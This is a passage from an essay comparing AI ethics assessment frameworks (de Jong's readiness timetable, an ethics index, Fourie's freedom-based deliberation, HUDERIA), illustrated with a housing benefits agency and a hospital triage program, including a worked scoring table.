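De Jong uses quantum technology as an example. Quantum computers are at an early stage, so de Jong recommends looking at who is driving their development and who is supposed to benefit. Quantum sensors are closer to use, so their likely effects deserve more attention. Possible catastrophes are an exception. A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, which may justify preparing for that outcome now if there are realistic grounds for expecting it.

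This exception matters for advanced AI because developers who write threat models for loss of control are assessing outcomes of systems that don't yet exist. On de Jong's account, the severity of the danger can justify this, but only if there is evidence that the danger is technically feasible. A similar condition makes Jonas's rule about catastrophic gambles workable.

The rest of the timetable is harder to apply to AI, because companies keep changing AI systems after deploying them. A language model may be at level 9 as a chatbot, at level 7 as an agent that a few offices are testing, and at level 3 as a replacement for a whole department. An update can add a new use overnight. The assessor therefore has to place each use on the scale separately, as de Jong does with the different quantum technologies, and do so again after a major update.

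A more basic problem is that people give many AI systems their meaning after release. Laboratory tests could have shown little about whether users would regard a chatbot as a friend, or whether officials would come to see a benefits decision as the program's. These changes become visible at level 9, where de Jong expects meaning-oriented methods to become less relevant. For AI, it would be better to add the study of outcomes as a system matures without reducing the study of meaning. The framework allows this, since it is a rule of thumb and permits exceptions that the assessor can justify.

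The early stage is still valuable because the housing agency can discuss, before it buys anything, whether a check is meant to catch fraud or to make sure that people receive the right amount. Once it has signed a five-year contract for fraud detection, that discussion is likely to have much less influence. De Jong's framework helps an assessor choose the questions, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a project because of the answers.

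### Separate reviews and an ethics index

Among Russian scholars, Sinyukova and Smirnov propose keeping ethical review separate from humanitarian review (the Russian adjective refers to the humanities, not disaster relief). Garbuk and Ugleva propose weighing a system's social good against its reliability. Ugleva, Shilova and Karpova propose an ethics index for medical AI.

Separate reviews have a clear advantage, because a single panel would probably spend most of its meeting on subjects with clear rules and ready data. In a hospital, one panel could check a triage program for consent, privacy and discrimination, leaving another free to study how the program affects nurses' judgement and patients' trust.

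Problems arise when someone has to combine the results. Suppose a hospital uses its own simple index, with five criteria graded from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Criterion | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 7 |
| Privacy | 8 | 7 |
| Equal treatment | 8 | 6 |
| Clear explanations | 7 | 6 |
| Contact between nurse and patient | 1 | 6 |
| **Average** | **6.6** | **6.4** |

Program A wins, although it almost eliminates contact between nurses and patients, because its high grades for accuracy and privacy make up for the low one. If the hospital instead multiplies the five grades and takes the fifth root, very low grades reduce the result more, so A falls to about 5.3 while B stays at about 6.4. The hospital could also require at least 4 on every criterion, which would exclude A. The choice between these formulas largely determines whether the hospital may trade human contact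 for accuracy, and a statistician may make that choice without realising that it has this effect.

Weighing social good against reliability raises a similar issue. If a large enough benefit can make up for lower reliability, the assessor also has to consider who benefits and who suffers from the failures. A minimum level of reliability for every group would protect people such as the triage patients who speak the hospital's language poorly.

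An index is still useful. If one reviewer gives Program A a 1 for human contact and another gives it a 6, they know what to discuss. A hospital can also see whether a new version has become worse, and patients' groups can challenge published weights more easily than an unexplained verdict. These advantages depend on the hospital publishing the separate grades along with the total.

### Adding freedom to risk

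*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) starts from a different complaint, that AI regulation concentrates on risk and has no good way to assess how AI could benefit people. Ebers made the same criticism of the AI Act. Fourie's framework is meant to help policymakers decide whether and how to respond to an AI system, and Fourie wants them to use it alongside risk tiers.

Fourie combines risk assessment with a philosophical account of freedom. He draws on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between freedom from interference and the capacity for self-mastery, on Amartya Sen's work on capabilities, and on Charles Taylor, who separated the options people have from their ability to act on them. From these he derives two dimensions of freedom. Freedom as capability concerns what people are able to do because of conditions such as health and education. Freedom as opportunity concerns the options open to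 them and the obstacles in their way.

The procedure has three stages, which he calls spaces. In the coordinative space, policymakers and representatives of the other groups set the limits, the rules and the deadline. They also agree in advance what will happen if there is no consensus. In the communicative space, a wider group discusses the system. This group includes people the system affects, its developers, experts the developers don't employ, and interpreters who explain technical matters and help people express their views. They use the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a starting point, and for each subject they judge whether the system constrains freedom, enables it or does both.

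Fourie doesn't want these judgements converted into numbers. Instead, the participants keep an "argument log" of claims and replies. In the decision space, facilitators check whether the process followed the rules, and interpreters check whether the record is fair. The decision-makers then apply the agreed voting rule and publish their reasons and the remaining disagreements.

In the case of the housing agency, a mother who works nights might welcome a program that lets her apply at three in the morning in her own language, which the office never let her do. A man who can't read well might lose the help of the official who used to go through the form with him. A standard risk assessment could record his loss but would include little about what the mother gained. The participants would probably judge the program's effect as mixed, and their reasons would be in the log. The agency might then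 keep both the night-time service and a staffed office.

This procedure gives the affected people a stronger position than HUDERIA does, since their representatives help set the rules and are present at the decision. Policymakers still have the final say. Fourie wants those affected to identify themselves in response to an open invitation, but a man who can't read well is unlikely to answer one. The agency would have to look for him through food banks or advice centres.

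The development goals cover health, education, work and fair institutions, but they also leave out parts of human life such as friendship and the exercise of judgement. Participants can raise these when they define capability for a particular system, though they may keep to the listed goals if time is short. The assessment also depends on how participants understand freedom. Someone who thinks of it mainly as non-interference may see no loss when an AI system replaces an official, while a follower of Sen will want to know what the claimant can still do.

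Fourie expects the procedure to be time-consuming but not prohibitively so. He reports no trial of it, so nobody knows whether it would change policymakers' decisions, or whether a log of several hundred arguments would help them much when they vote.

### One claim under each procedure

The differences are easiest to see with one anthropological claim, such as the claim that a person whose housing benefit is at stake is owed a conversation with an official who can change the decision.

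| Procedure | What becomes of the claim | How the agency could set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | A graded effect, or a reason to find the program incompatible with human rights | By ranking other effects higher or finding that the benefits outweigh it |
| Two levels | A feature that the program lacks | By deciding that the task doesn't require it |
| Ethics readiness | A topic for debate before the purchase | By concentrating on measurable outcomes after the launch |
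| Ethics index | One grade among several | By making up for it with high grades elsewhere |
| Deliberation about freedom | An argument on record, with a verbal judgement | By outvoting it and publishing the reasons |

A grade records that somebody considers the missing conversation a loss, and roughly how large a loss compared with others, but not why. Suppose the team gives the loss a 2 for scale because claimants are anxious without a conversation and because nobody answers to them for the decision. The agency then adds a friendly chatbot, surveys show that claimants are calmer, and the team lowers the grade to 1, even though there is still nobody who can change the decision or answer for it. An official who sees only the grades would think the agency had dealt with part of the original complaint, but wouldn't know which part remained.

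Keeping the reasons next to the grade would solve this, and Raman and colleagues do something similar when they explain each rating. But it would not stop the agency from trading the conversation for something else. To prevent that, the agency has to decide before grading starts that some claims can't be traded. HUDERIA allows this through the finding of incompatibility, and a hospital can do it by setting a minimum grade. The agency can't use the scores to decide which claims these are, because that decision determines how the scores may be used.

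A claim without a score can also guide a decision, usually as a condition. The agency could adopt the program only if an official speaks to every household before stopping its payments. Speaking to 10,000 flagged households for 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours a year. The agency can set this condition without calculating the value of a conversation, but it still needs the risk assessor's figures to see how much staff time the condition would take and how many wrongful suspensions it might prevent.

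This works less well when the hours are not available. Suppose the same officials could use the 2,500 hours to process 2,500 new applications from families waiting for their first payment. The claim that people are owed a conversation doesn't settle how many families should wait longer for it. The agency may be able to avoid the conflict, for instance by limiting the conversations to households whose rent is due within the month. If it can't, it has to choose, and its choice will imply that one use of the time matters more, even if no one writes down a number.

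Defenders of scoring can fairly say that it is better to make such a choice openly and in the same way for everyone. If local offices each rely on their own sense of what claimants are owed, a family in one town may get a conversation while a family in the next gets a letter. A published rule would prevent this, but it doesn't have to be a formula. "No suspension before a conversation, except where the claimant has refused two appointments" is consistent, contains no score, and gives a claimant something definite to appeal to.

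Researchers could test how much the form of the judgement matters by giving the same benefits program to 30 teams of officials, ten using a scoring formula, ten using grades with written reasons and ten using an argument log. They could then compare how many teams in each group kept the conversation, how closely the teams within each group agreed, and whether claimants who read the decisions could tell why the officials had made them.
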